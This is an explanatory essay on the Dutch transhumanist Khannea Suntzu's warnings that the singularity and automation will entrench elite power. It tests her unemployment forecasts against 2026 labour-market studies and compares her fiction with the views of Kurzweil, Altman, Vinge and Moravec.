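# Khannea Suntzu's warnings that the singularity will entrench elite power and inequality

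## Who Khannea Suntzu is and what she warns of

Khannea Suntzu is a Dutch transhumanist writer and artist. Since about 2010 she has argued that advanced technology could ruin or kill much of humanity if it arrives in a society run for its richest members. She campaigns for longer lives and for industry in space, and she objects to the social order that she expects to control such technology, not to the technology itself.

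The technological singularity is a supposed point at which machines smarter than people make change too fast and too deep to foresee. The mathematician I. J. Good described the usual mechanism in 1965: a machine that can improve its own design builds a better designer, and the process repeats, raising intelligence each time, without human control. Istvan, in *What If One Country Achieves the Singularity First*, contrasts several definitions. For Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer who spread the idea in the 1990s, the singularity is the moment when growing superintelligence makes human ways of understanding the world obsolete. For the inventor Ray Kurzweil, it is a period of technological change so rapid that human life never returns to what it was. Kurzweil looks forward to it, and the philosopher Stephen Cave, in an interview with Guernica, described the hope of Kurzweil and others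 that a superintelligence would solve human problems such as limited resources. Cave also placed this hope in a line of promises, going back to the epic of Gilgamesh, that the present generation will be the one to defeat death. The philosopher Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argued that the self-improvement story rests on implausible assumptions about growth. Much of the harm Suntzu describes comes before any superintelligence does, so her warnings depend only partly on that dispute.

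Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death. Its adherents use the word "posthuman" for the being that might result, one descended from or built on humans but changed beyond present human limits. R. U. Sirius, who edited the transhumanist magazine h+ in the late 2000s, recalled in Mindplex that people in the movement then talked mostly about life extension and other enhancements, and that copying minds into machines was still a very speculative idea. An obvious objection is that enhancements will go to those who can pay. Yoon, in the journal *Zygon*, accepts that the technology could greatly improve people's lives but warns that it could also leave a techno-elite in control of a large underclass. Suntzu makes a similar complaint from inside the movement.

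### Her public work and what survives of it

Much of Suntzu's public activity took place in Second Life, a virtual world where people act through avatars. In May 2014, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank on the social effects of new technology, put her on a panel there with Philip Rosedale, the founder of Second Life, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. In its speaker notes, IEET (2014) introduced her as a Second Life artist who had made her avatar's name her legal one. It also placed her on the far left and called her a "technoprogressive", meaning someone who wants rapid technological progress together with social reform. Her causes already included life extension and basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need or work.

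She had addressed the same circle four years earlier. *TransVision 2010* (2010), an announcement of speakers, describes the event as a global transhumanist convention in Milan from 22 to 24 October 2010, led by the Italian Transhumanist Association. One of the speakers was Mike Treder, then IEET's managing director. The same people tended to be involved in the places where Suntzu appeared. Hank Pellissier, a later managing director of IEET, founded the website Transhumanity.net and edited an anthology about ending death. Lifeboat Foundation's notice for the anthology, *Human Destiny is to Eliminate Death*, lists an essay by Suntzu, "Living Forever — the Biggest Fear in the most Audacious Hope". The notice also credits her with coverage in Le Monde and Forbes, but gives no dates or headlines.

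Khannea Suntzu sits on one of the advisory boards of the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, meaning dangers that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. She also kept a blog, where she published a speculative series about life a century ahead. In *2113/5*, Suntzu (2014) gave six outlets, including IEET and Transhumanity, permission to reprint the series.

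Little of her work is still easy to find. Her blog no longer turns up in web searches. Some of the fiction survives on a private website. Its owner, McHale, warns in *Suzy McHale's Journal* that links to other sites will "inevitably (and frustratingly) vanish". IEET still hosts at least two of the essays, both from 2016. Only a single sentence in a biography remains of the Milan talk, and only the title remains of the essay on living forever. Outlets that had her permission to reprint her work may still have other pieces.

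That leaves two short biographies on the Lifeboat Foundation's website as the most compact statements of her beliefs. Both are undated and unsigned. They summarize her positions with no evidence and hardly any reasoning, so they are weaker sources than an essay in her own words. Their order is still clear. The older one mentions the 2010 talk as a highlight, and the newer one calls her a ChatGPT specialist, so it was written after that chatbot's release in late 2022.

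### The Singularity we deserve

In the older biography, Lifeboat Foundation's *Khannea Suntzu*, her most pressing concern is the exhaustion of energy sources, specifically peak oil, the point after which world oil production declines. In Milan she proposed space power systems as the ideal answer. These would collect solar energy in orbit and send it to Earth, but she conceded that they were nearly unaffordable. Without them, she said, governments would have to change international energy policy radically.

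Her other concern is unemployment. She holds that it has risen by 1 to 2 per cent every year since the late 1990s and that governments doctor the statistics. She cites places such as the former Soviet Union as examples of what happens to a society when such processes go on long enough. Social collapse, she argues, could come to endanger all of humanity, and this becomes more likely if elites respond by tightening their grip "ever more ruthlessly" on whatever they regard as their own.

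The singularity comes only at the end of this sequence, and Suntzu expects it to reflect the society that exists when it arrives: "We'll get the Singularity we deserve." In her view, people who want decent values afterward have to establish them beforehand, and she sees no other way to stop a singularity from killing "great slices of humanity".

Suntzu differs from Kurzweil largely on timing. If a superintelligence arrives soon enough, it might relieve scarcity before scarcity does much damage. In Suntzu's account, the shortages come first, and the struggle over them may settle who owns the machines before they can help.

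The biography doesn't explain why elites would choose to grab rather than share, but Suntzu does in *Worst case scenario* (Suntzu, 2016), a June 2016 essay that is the fullest surviving text on the subject. She imagines the year 2035 without a basic income and treats the choice as a matter of cost. The rich can pay either for redistribution or for private security, fortified compounds, mass surveillance, prisons and armed drones, all of which she expects to become cheaper and more effective as technology advances. She warns that if "bunkerization is cheaper than socialization", meaning that this protection costs the rich less than redistribution, most of humanity is in serious trouble.

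She gives no figures for either cost, and five months earlier, in an essay for IEET on technological unemployment (the loss of jobs to machines faster than new jobs for people appear), she had expected welfare and development aid to be substantially cheaper than police and border defences. The June essay is explicitly a worst case, so she may not have changed her mind, and both essays may be guesses about costs that nobody knows. Which option is cheaper matters a great deal to her argument. If sharing is cheaper, self-interest alone should push elites towards a basic income, and the main danger is that they will be slow to see this. Appeals to their self-interest will fail if repression is cheaper.

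The essay's worst case also stops short of the mass death in the biography. Suntzu thinks it implausible that elites would release lethal diseases against everyone else, because the resulting desperation would overwhelm any security force. She believes that a population of more than ten billion could survive for centuries on a hot, crowded and ravaged planet, without a major nuclear war or a great die-off. Of the two kinds of existential risk, this is closer to a lasting loss of humanity's prospects than to extinction, although she doubts that such a world could last for millennia.

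The outcome she fears could be called "neo-feudalism", a society in which a few owners hold wealth and power and everyone else depends on their favour. She does not use that term in the essay, and she uses "feudalistic" only once, for the warlord territories she expects to form outside the cities. She pictures the poor inside the cities as far from docile or dependent. Black markets flourish there, and anyone with ambition becomes part hacker, part gangster and part garage scientist. Favour still matters in one respect, since she predicts that being interesting to the elites will be one way to get rich.

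She admits at the end of the essay that a basic income would not be enough to prevent all this. People need to believe that they can get ahead, and redistribution will not convince them if it leaves the privileges of the rich intact. Elites will also feel compelled to defend the privileges they keep.

### From peak oil to capitalism

The newer biography, also under the title Lifeboat Foundation's *Khannea Suntzu*, gives a noticeably different picture of her concerns.

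| Subject | Older biography | Newer biography |
|---|---|---|
| Chief danger | Energy depletion, specifically peak oil | Capitalism itself |
| What makes matters worse | Elites consolidating what they consider theirs | Pursuit of profit at the expense of society, the environment and fair access to technology |
| Unemployment | Up 1 to 2 per cent a year behind doctored statistics; no cause named | A result of automation, behind misleading statistics; no figure |
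| Basic income | Global, with an additional national one | Global and national |
| Main hope | Good values in place before the singularity | Life extension |
| Artificial intelligence | No mention beyond the singularity | An aid to thought and art, and a bridge to machine intelligence |

The rewrite no longer mentions peak oil or elites, or uses the word "singularity". Peak oil had probably stopped being her main concern well before then, because in her January 2016 essay she already judged technological unemployment to be arguably the more urgent problem in the short run.

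The claim that "capitalism itself has become an existential risk to humanity" replaces them. This shifts the blame from elites to the economic system. Elites choose to hoard, and voters or rivals could in principle stop them, but a system that rewards profit over stability would keep doing so under different owners. The remedy would have to change the rules of the economy as well as the people at the top. It is harder to tell how far Suntzu's own views have changed. According to Lifeboat Foundation, she has made the claim about capitalism for more than a decade, which would date it to the early 2010s at the latest. The older biography has nothing like it, though IEET's description of her as far left in 2014 suggests that she already held a similar view, even if she didn't yet phrase it that way.

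Life extension is also a long-standing cause of hers, as the 2014 panel shows. The newer biography adds an argument that it could save everyone, including people who have no particular wish to live to 150. The argument is that people who expect very long lives will stop seeing themselves as disposable. They will then have less patience for short-term thinking and the reckless use of resources, which should lead to better government.

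This assumes that the treatments reach most people. Suntzu's own June 2016 essay gives reason to doubt that. It describes desperate cities where people experiment on themselves and transhumanist technology advances quickly, and it suggests that the rich may deliberately foster those conditions to benefit from the results. If the first people to live for centuries are those who could already afford the compounds and the drones, life extension would lengthen their hold on power. They might well take a long view of the planet, but they would also have less reason than any earlier ruling class to make way for someone else. The newer biography doesn't address this problem or who will own the AI systems that now interest her.

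Basic income and hidden unemployment are the two themes that the newer biography keeps intact from the older one. The newer version also attributes the job losses to automation, while the older one gives no cause. Without mass unemployment, a basic income would have far less to repair, and the rich would have far fewer desperate people to wall out.

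## Her argument from mass unemployment to social collapse

Suntzu gave her fullest account of how unemployment could bring down whole societies in her January 2016 essay for IEET. The essay is angry, and she supports few steps of her argument with evidence. But the order of causes is clear, and events in the ten years since bear on several of her forecasts.

### From lost jobs to mass migration

Suntzu's argument starts with machines taking over work in free-market economies. She treats this as settled: "Technological unemployment is real", she writes, and about as inconvenient for believers in free markets as climate change. She considers it urgent because job losses could do serious damage much sooner than climate change and peak oil, which she thinks may take fifty years or more to cause their worst damage. She doesn't explain why displaced workers would fail to find other work. The closest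 she comes is a remark that fast, unpredictable advances keep destabilizing industries, and with them incomes and welfare entitlements that people had thought reliable.

Suntzu expects poor countries with young populations to suffer first. Her example is Egypt, which she describes as having very fast population growth, few natural resources, a modest industrial base and unstable regions nearby. Such a country already struggles to find work for its young people, and she expects climate change and resource depletion to make matters worse. She estimates that a few hundred thousand people were migrating to rich countries when she wrote, and expects tens or even hundreds of millions to do so once machines have taken enough jobs.

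Egypt is an odd example for an argument about machines, because a population that outgrows a modest industrial base would leave young people without work even if nobody built another robot. Automation would add to the problem if it stopped poor countries from creating jobs in the usual way, by attracting factories with low wages. Suntzu gets close to this point when she quotes a warning that China, with its brittle politics and its dependence on rapid growth, could be "ground zero" for disruption by robots, but she doesn't apply it to Egypt.

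In rich countries, she expects populist politicians to win votes by turning people against outsiders. She concedes that closing the borders can work for a while, and even be profitable. But she argues that it makes people on the other side poorer and angrier, and she warns of a successor to Daesh, the Islamic State group, that will be worse than the original.

Governments can then spend on welfare at home and aid abroad, or on police, prisons, drone strikes and guarded borders, and she expects them to do some of each. She also thinks a basic income will become indispensable, with a much lower stipend for people in poor countries so that they stay where they are. (The stipend could backfire, since people too poor to emigrate might spend it on the journey.) She expects a painful delay before governments introduce a basic income, and another before they make it large enough to hold society together.

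Korinek and Juelfs (2022) reached a more cautious version of the same conclusion in a Brookings working paper. If wages fall sharply, a society can avoid mass misery only by distributing income outside the labour market. It could do this through benefits or through widespread ownership of capital, which Suntzu's essay leaves out.

She finally extends her argument beyond the poor, writing that the process that makes the unemployed irrelevant may eventually make whoever is left "equally irrelevant in the bigger picture". She doesn't describe how, but she calls the dangers of a badly handled singularity an offspring of technological unemployment, so she probably means that machines would first make workers unnecessary and later everyone else. She also wonders whether other intelligent species died out at this stage, which would explain why the cosmos is so quiet. This is the most speculative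 part of the essay. Unemployment alone doesn't kill people who still have an income, so whether irrelevance leads to extinction depends on who controls that income, which she doesn't discuss.

### Whether welfare costs less than repression

Suntzu's only evidence that welfare and aid are cheaper than repression in the long run is that this was "already true in ancient Rome". She doesn't say which Roman policies she means or what they cost, and she gives no modern budgets.

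Another part of the essay contains the beginnings of a better argument. If repression makes its targets poorer and angrier, each round creates a need for the next, and spending on it keeps growing. Welfare should have this effect much less, if at all, so over a long enough period repression would cost more, even if it was cheaper at first. But this argument holds only while angry people can still do damage. Surveillance and cheap drones might contain them at a falling cost per person, which is what she came to fear in her June 2016 essay.

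The two essays conflict less than they seem to, because they count costs to different people. In January Suntzu was thinking mostly of governments and national income, and in June of what the rich would have to pay. Welfare might save a country money overall but still cost its richest residents more than a guarded compound, because they would pay much of the tax for it. Her January claim about the total could therefore be right, and she would still have good reason to expect the rich to resist.

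### What the rich do in her account

The January essay predicts that "very soon" all rich people in all rich countries will have to pay more tax. Rich people everywhere will also be less free to use their money, because states will put up more effective barriers against untaxed capital. Everyone else in the developed world will accept a lower standard of living to pay for border security and foreign aid. In the older Lifeboat Foundation biography, by contrast, the elites are tightening their hold on what they have.

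The biography and the essay only partly support the idea that the elites' attempt to hold on to power causes the collapse. In the biography, years of rising unemployment cause it, and the elites only make it more dangerous. In the essay, the first causes are automation, population growth and scarce resources, and the powerful mainly add delay. Suntzu expects people to make a living from denying technological unemployment, as some already did from denying climate change, and she thinks that sacrifices will come too late. She also spreads the blame beyond the elites, saying that most people she knows in western Europe don't really care about refugees or the very poor.

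The texts fit together best as a sequence in which elites hold on for as long as they can, and then governments, faced with disorder, force them to pay. This assumes that governments can force them. Pueyo's *AI*, a newsletter essay about the transition to an economy of abundance, describes a similar path, in which fewer people work, those who do earn millions, and the inequality pushes taxes up. But Pueyo's high earners are free to move and want to avoid the taxes, which leads to social conflict. If they can move that easily, Suntzu's first forecast, a basic income funded by taxing the rich, depends on her second, barriers to capital, because without effective barriers the rich can take their money elsewhere before it is taxed.

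### The claim about hidden unemployment

According to the older biography, mass unemployment is already under way, with the real rate rising "1 to 2 %" every year since the late 1990s. This could mean percentage points, so that 5 per cent becomes 6 or 7 per cent a year later, or growth relative to the rate itself, so that 5 per cent becomes 5.05 or 5.1 per cent. Over the 28 years from 1998 to 2026, the two readings produce very different rates.

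Suntzu distrusts official unemployment figures, so a fairer starting point is the number of people with jobs, which doesn't depend on who counts as unemployed. If *E* is the share of adults in work and *u* is the true unemployment rate, then *E* / (1 − *u*) is the share of adults who either have a job or should count as unemployed. According to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), 61.8 per cent of American adults were in the labour force that month and 4 per cent of those were unemployed, so about 59.3 per cent of adults had jobs. The table assumes a true unemployment rate of 5 per cent in 1998.

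| Yearly rise in unemployment | True rate in 2026 | Adults working or unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 33% | 89% |
| 2 percentage points | 61% | 152% |
| 1 per cent of the rate | 6.6% | 64% |
| 2 per cent of the rate | 8.7% | 65% |
| Official US figures, November 2026 | 4% | 61.8% |

Two points a year is impossible, because it would require one and a half times as many adults as the country has. One point a year would mean that nearly nine in ten adults either had a job or wanted one, which leaves little room for pensioners, students and parents at home. The biography names no country and probably dates from the early 2010s, so Suntzu wasn't making a claim about America in 2026. Still, a trend that was supposed to end in collapse ought to be visible by now in the world's largest economy.

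The relative reading is believable. It would add roughly 2 to 3 per cent of adults to the official count of the unemployed, and some such people certainly exist. When Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, included graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking for one, the group's unemployment rate rose by nearly two percentage points. The official rate can also fall because people leave the labour market, as Rainey (2026) pointed out it did in November, in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. The workforce had shrunk by a million in a year. So Suntzu has a point about the statistics, but on this reading unemployment has risen by less than four points in 28 years, far too little to bring down a society.

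### What AI has done to jobs so far

Her forecast could still come true if AI, unlike earlier machines, causes mass unemployment. As of late 2026, economists have not found that it has, though several have found that young people are having more trouble getting started in the kinds of work AI can do.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll provider ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The firms together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people in any month. The study sorted occupations into five groups by how much of their work a language model could take over. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. Even in the most exposed group, it rose by about 4 per cent.

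Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer beginners, not because more of them lost or left their jobs. The declines came in occupations where people use AI more to automate tasks than to assist with them.

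AI is a plausible but unproven cause of the employment gap for young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) note that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked and remains when they exclude technology firms. But it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. Some of the gap also opened before generative AI was widely used.

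Evidence from Denmark gives more reason to doubt that AI is already replacing beginners. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, knew which workplaces had adopted chatbots. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared users with non-users before and after chatbots arrived. They could rule out an average effect of more than 2 per cent on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Early-career employment in exposed occupations had also declined in Denmark, but the firms that had adopted chatbots weren't responsible for the decline. However, the records end in December 2024, so they cover none of the systems released since, and a firm may put off hiring because it expects AI to do the work later.

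Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a commentary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment had risen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to AI, especially among the young. People in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not losing their old ones any faster. Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, either compared with the previous four summers or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. These findings could both be right, because a slow deterioration since 2022 would already have affected the earlier summers that Fairlie and Wu used for comparison.

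Graduates who find work can also do badly, for example by settling for worse jobs. According to *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, initial employment among the graduates most exposed to AI fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13 per cent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, examined unemployment insurance claims in California, where much of the AI industry is based. Up to May 2026, they found no statewide surge in claims from occupations exposed to AI. Claims did rise among exposed workers with college degrees, and rose sharply in the San Francisco Bay Area. Such claims mostly come from people who have lost a job, so they are a poor guide to beginners who never got one. Nationally, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings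 Institution found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure had stayed largely steady since 2022, according to NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?*. The Budget Lab still saw no clear link between AI use and employment in October 2026, EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reported.

Direct counts of lost jobs are small. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, cites a Goldman Sachs tally of 208,000 layoffs that American companies had attributed to AI since May 2023. The US labour force shrank by almost as many people, 178,000, in November 2026 alone. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3 per cent said that they had lost a job to AI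 since 2023, while about 9 per cent credited it with a promotion or other advancement. These answers do not include jobs that people were never offered.

Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from its growth before the pandemic. The researchers who made the estimate caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall.

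AI could also hurt workers through their pay. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025 and found that real wage growth had fallen by 6.7 per cent in those that used AI most, with no effect on employment. The effect on wages was worst for the lowest earners and not significant for top earners. If that is right, inequality is growing without the unemployment that Suntzu expected to drive it. However, Edlich and Slok work for Apollo, an investment firm, and their result is hard to reconcile with the Danish study or with the payroll data, in which base pay had hardly adjusted.

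None of this rules out much larger losses later. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2025 prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years, and that period has not ended. Many labour economists think this outcome unlikely. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, expects unpleasant disruption over years or decades but no lasting mass unemployment, and asks what an economy would do with all the extra output if so few people had work. Historically, people have spent the gains from new machines on other things, and making those things has created jobs. This would no longer create work for people if machines could do the new jobs too. Suntzu's argument depends on machines being able to do so, but she never explains why they would be.

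### Her other forecasts ten years on

She expected people to become poorer because their governments were spending more on borders and foreign aid. Living standards in the United States have recently fallen, as she predicted. Hourly wages there rose by 3 per cent over the year to November 2026, according to Rainey, while prices rose by 3.7 per cent. But one year in which prices rose faster than wages is weak evidence that such spending is the cause.

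Her forecasts about taxes and capital are almost impossible to score as she wrote them, because "very soon" gives no date and a single country that lowered taxes on its rich would refute a claim about all rich people in all rich countries. A fairer test would be whether the rich in most developed countries pay a larger share of their income in tax than they did in 2016. The global minimum tax, an international agreement that sets a minimum rate on large companies' profits, would count only in part, since it doesn't apply to private fortunes or keep them from crossing borders.

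Suntzu expected mass migration to follow once technological unemployment had taken hold worldwide, so people fleeing a war, for instance, don't confirm her forecast, however many there are. Net immigration to the United States has fallen, and the economist Dean Baker described it as near zero when he spoke to Xinhua about the November figures. This doesn't refute her either, because she expected rich countries to close their borders for a time, and a low number of arrivals doesn't show how many people want to come.

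Suntzu was half right about denial, since she foresaw that people could profit from denying the problem but not from advertising it. Fairlie and Wu quote Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, as calling talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". Other business leaders are among the most vocal in saying that it will. Elon Musk has called for a "Universal HIGH INCOME" paid by the federal government, which the basic income campaigner Scott Santens dismissed as "a marketing tactic", according to Slashdot's *Tech CEOs Call for a Universal Basic Income*. Suntzu's comparison with climate change is also unfair to the sceptics for now, because the evidence on jobs is still so mixed.

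The delays Suntzu predicted for basic income can't begin until people need it, and with American unemployment at 4 per cent, most people don't yet need it to replace a wage. Slashdot's report suggests that many economists would prefer narrower measures such as retraining. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants governments to use the proceeds of AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Irwin and Brown report that he argues workers with several job offers can demand better pay and conditions. A monthly payment alone doesn't give them those offers, and Suntzu conceded something similar in June 2016, when she wrote that people also need to believe they can get ahead.

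## Her imagined futures and those of the singularity optimists

Two years before the IEET essays, Suntzu described a future in which things go right in her six-part "2113" series, dated January to June 2014. Its solar system holds more than two trillion people, most of them software, who live in comfort and almost never die. She calls this a preferred future, so the stories are a good guide to what she thought a society would have to go through to avoid the disaster she warns of.

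### The conditions for a good outcome

Suntzu's first condition is that there be no great catastrophe or collapse. AI must also arrive gradually, without displacing large sections of humanity or the values of existing cultures. Freedom, free trade and democracy must last, which she considers somewhat implausible. Everyone must grow richer, with the elites gaining enormously. Otherwise, she thinks, there could still be "something resembling a Singularity" in a century, but with only a few hundred million posthumans left. That would be a loss of more than nine in ten of the about seven billion people alive when she wrote this.

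Her plot is soon hard to reconcile with these conditions. About 90 per cent of people become unemployable, so by "displacing" people she must mean something worse than taking their jobs, probably killing them or pushing them out of society. The elites, who were supposed to gain enormously, lose most of their wealth in the 2020s.

### How the rich lose

In the story, most countries start experimenting with basic income in the mid-2020s, and most early schemes fail because the people with the highest incomes move away. In the 2030s governments adopt matching tax codes, so these "tax nomads" run out of countries to live in, assets to buy and banks to hide their money in. A few oligarchs hold on in the last authoritarian states. Suntzu had therefore already thought about capital flight, which would also threaten the tax on the rich in her January 2016 essay.

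By 2030, people who are out of work know they will never have another job. Before 2040, 90 per cent of people can't compete with machines that think thousands of times faster. They have an income but little to do, and many spend their time in Exavana, a vast online game that gives them a sense of purpose. Taxes keep rising, and in the 2040s the privileged who refuse to pay them sell what they own and leave for the Moon and nearby space, and later the asteroid belt. The move is expensive and very uncomfortable, but they prosper.

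Suntzu gives two main reasons for the majority's victory. Police repression starts to fail in 2019, after whistle-blowers expose government crimes, and people who have experienced freedom in virtual worlds become angry activists when they log off. In the sixth instalment she adds that it took "a lot of political violence" to win a basic income. None of this explains why people who own no machines defeat those who do. The unemployed can't strike, and the drones and surveillance she describes in her June 2016 essay would make an uprising much harder. In the stories she may simply have assumed a victory that she later came to doubt.

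Her death tolls also contradict each other. In the first instalment, very few people die on the way to 2113. In the third, she suggests that "maybe a billion lives" were lost in the third world because politicians introduced basic income too late. In the fifth, a few tens of millions die between 2025 and 2045 because of bad planning and poor judgement. The first and third instalments carry the same date, so she was more likely careless than changing her mind. The billion is still the most revealing figure, because she mentions it only in passing. Even her good outcome might include that many early deaths among the world's poorest people.

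### Scarcity and privilege in 2113

By 2113 machines do the work and everyone receives a basic income. In most places it buys a standard of living millions of times higher than that of the richest person in 2013. Yet Suntzu thinks people will still compete despite this abundance. Minds run on computing material, and those that can buy more of it can do more, so the most successful could outcompete everyone else by a factor of millions. Voters respond by taxing away well over 90 per cent of each gain the moment someone makes it. She calls this a "displacement tax", because anyone who owns a lot of a scarce resource keeps it from other people.

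Bodies and good locations also stay scarce. More than a trillion citizens live as software in the Earth's crust, and fewer than five billion people on the planet can afford a body. Even the software has rich and poor districts, because computers work better when they are cool. A site at 150 degrees Celsius is like the Hamptons, a resort area for wealthy New Yorkers, and one at 400 degrees is a slum.

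Power is even scarcer in Suntzu's preferred future. Google has merged with a bank on the Moon, and the combined company is the reference point for all tax rates and holds the code that makes someone a legal person. Suntzu treats this as a historical oddity. Davis (2021), in *Whose Singularity*, argued that the pursuit of the singularity helps make the business corporation the highest authority over social life, and in Suntzu's future one corporation nearly holds that position.

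The settlement is fragile. In the sixth instalment, a libertarian known as Chairman One wants a second bank to compete with Google's. He has moved from Earth to the Moon, then to Mars's moon Phobos and on to the asteroid belt to escape taxes. Under his plan, taxes and everyone's basic income would fall. The trillions of software citizens would face about ten years of austerity. The last fifty million largely natural humans, whose way of life is very expensive, would lose everything. They would have to accept upgrades or give up their citizenship and live as protected animals, "pets in a zoo". Suntzu expects Chairman One to get his way.

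Her other fiction is mostly harsher. In "Ceres", from 2018, 93 per cent of an asteroid colony's citizens live on a dividend from the colony. They admit only a small quota of immigrants, hold the rest in orbital camps and deport them. The dividend protects its recipients from poverty, but it also gives them something to defend against poorer people. In "Children of Prometheus", wars over migration have made Earth "a horrific place", and rivals in the race to settle Saturn's moons sabotage each other's ships.

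"Expulsion" is set in 2071, during a civil war in Armenia. The narrator, an injured sex worker whose visa is running out, buys a seat on a plane out of Yerevan. Most of the people who reach the departure tunnels are over 75, though they look younger, and they have money. In this story, life extension has arrived without the wiser government that Suntzu hopes it will bring, and it seems to help mainly those who can afford to escape.

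### The optimists' case

The singularity optimists expect much the same technology but are more confident that ordinary people will share in it. Ray Kurzweil's reason is that prices fall. In 2014 Joseph Ting, a public health academic in Queensland, wrote to him about the danger that elites would dominate the singularity. In *Potential for the elite to dominate the singularity* (Ting and Kurzweil, 2014), Kurzweil answered that only the rich can afford a new technology while it still works badly, and that it is "almost free" by the time it works well. Fifteen years earlier, he wrote, only the wealthy could afford mobile phones. By 2014 there were about six billion mobile phones, including a billion smartphones. On this view, the rich pay to develop and test products that everyone else later gets.

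Davis complains that Kurzweil and his allies do not say who will get to transcend human limits. That is unfair to Kurzweil, whose answer to Ting was, in effect, that everyone will once the technology works.

Kurzweil's later figures support the basic trend. In his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he wrote that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, which means the price fell by about 40 per cent a year over roughly 18 years. He also wrote that the cost of sequencing a human genome had fallen by about 99.997 per cent. He expects that in the 2030s people will connect their brains to computers in the cloud, which would make AI an extension of themselves rather than a competitor. But he concedes that many workers will first "feel the sting of economic disruption", and that humanity's survival is in question if it fails to meet the political and other challenges.

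Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also relies on falling prices, but gives politics a larger role. In his blog essay "The Gentle Singularity", Altman (2025) predicts that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He expects robots to build more robots, automated data centres to bring the cost of intelligence down towards that of electricity, and whole classes of jobs to disappear. He thinks people will find new things to want and to do, as they did after the industrial revolution. He also argues that the world will get richer so quickly that it can consider policies it could never afford before. This argument is probably his best reply to Suntzu, because the rich have less reason to resist a tax if they still get richer after paying it. Once AI systems reliably do what people want, he writes, the priority should be to make superintelligence cheap, widely available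 and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country".

### Two writers who offered less comfort

Vernor Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec expected equally great changes, but neither promised that people would share in the benefits. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described human extinction as one possibility, and perhaps not the most frightening one. He imagined minds much like ours surviving only as components of larger machines. As the singularity approached, he expected true technological unemployment to finally arrive, leaving productive work to "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". He also passed on a reviewer's warning that technology that makes individuals smarter "creates a rather sinister elite". Vinge thought competition made the singularity impossible to prevent, but people could still influence the conditions in which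 it began. Suntzu's line about getting the singularity we deserve expresses a very similar idea.

Moravec was much colder. In *The Extropian Creed*, Goertzel (2000) quotes a 1993 conversation in which Moravec called the social and economic effects of his robots "largely irrelevant", because people would be left behind like the second stage of a rocket. When the interviewer, Mark Dery, objected that he wouldn't compare extinct reptiles with people at the bottom of society, Moravec replied, "But I would."

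Goertzel, who later appeared on the 2014 panel with Suntzu, thought Moravec was playing devil's advocate. He had a wider complaint about the Extropians, a group of mostly libertarian transhumanists centred in California. They paid so little attention to how wealth would trickle down to everyone else that he wondered whether they took the idea seriously. One of them told him, half joking, that air should have a price and that people who couldn't pay should suffocate. Suntzu describes almost exactly this danger in the third instalment of the 2113 series. Someone who bought up a region's oxygen could suffocate a few million people within a week, and she says the only stable laws in the solar system are those that limit such purchases.

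### Which goods get cheap

The falling-price argument works well for phones. Ting replied to Kurzweil that a basic Nokia without internet access was not nearly as good as the latest iPhone, and that a similar gap in quality would persist for human enhancements. For many purposes this gap doesn't matter, since a cheap phone that makes calls and handles payments is useful even if someone else has a better one. Suntzu accepts this too, and imagines a 2030s with a simple, affordable therapy against ageing and full-body cosmetic surgery that costs less than owning a car.

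Computing is a harder case, because people can use it to compete. VentureBeat's *Rich people will be thousands of times smarter than poor people* describes a scenario in which a reader can afford to rent 1,000 cloud computers, Elon Musk can rent a million, and each one works as an extra piece of brain. Kurzweil answered that a girl in Africa with a $30 smartphone already has access to the world's knowledge, and that artificial brain tissue in the cloud would be just as accessible. His answer shows that she would have some of this extra brainpower, but it doesn't address the objection about how much more Musk would have.

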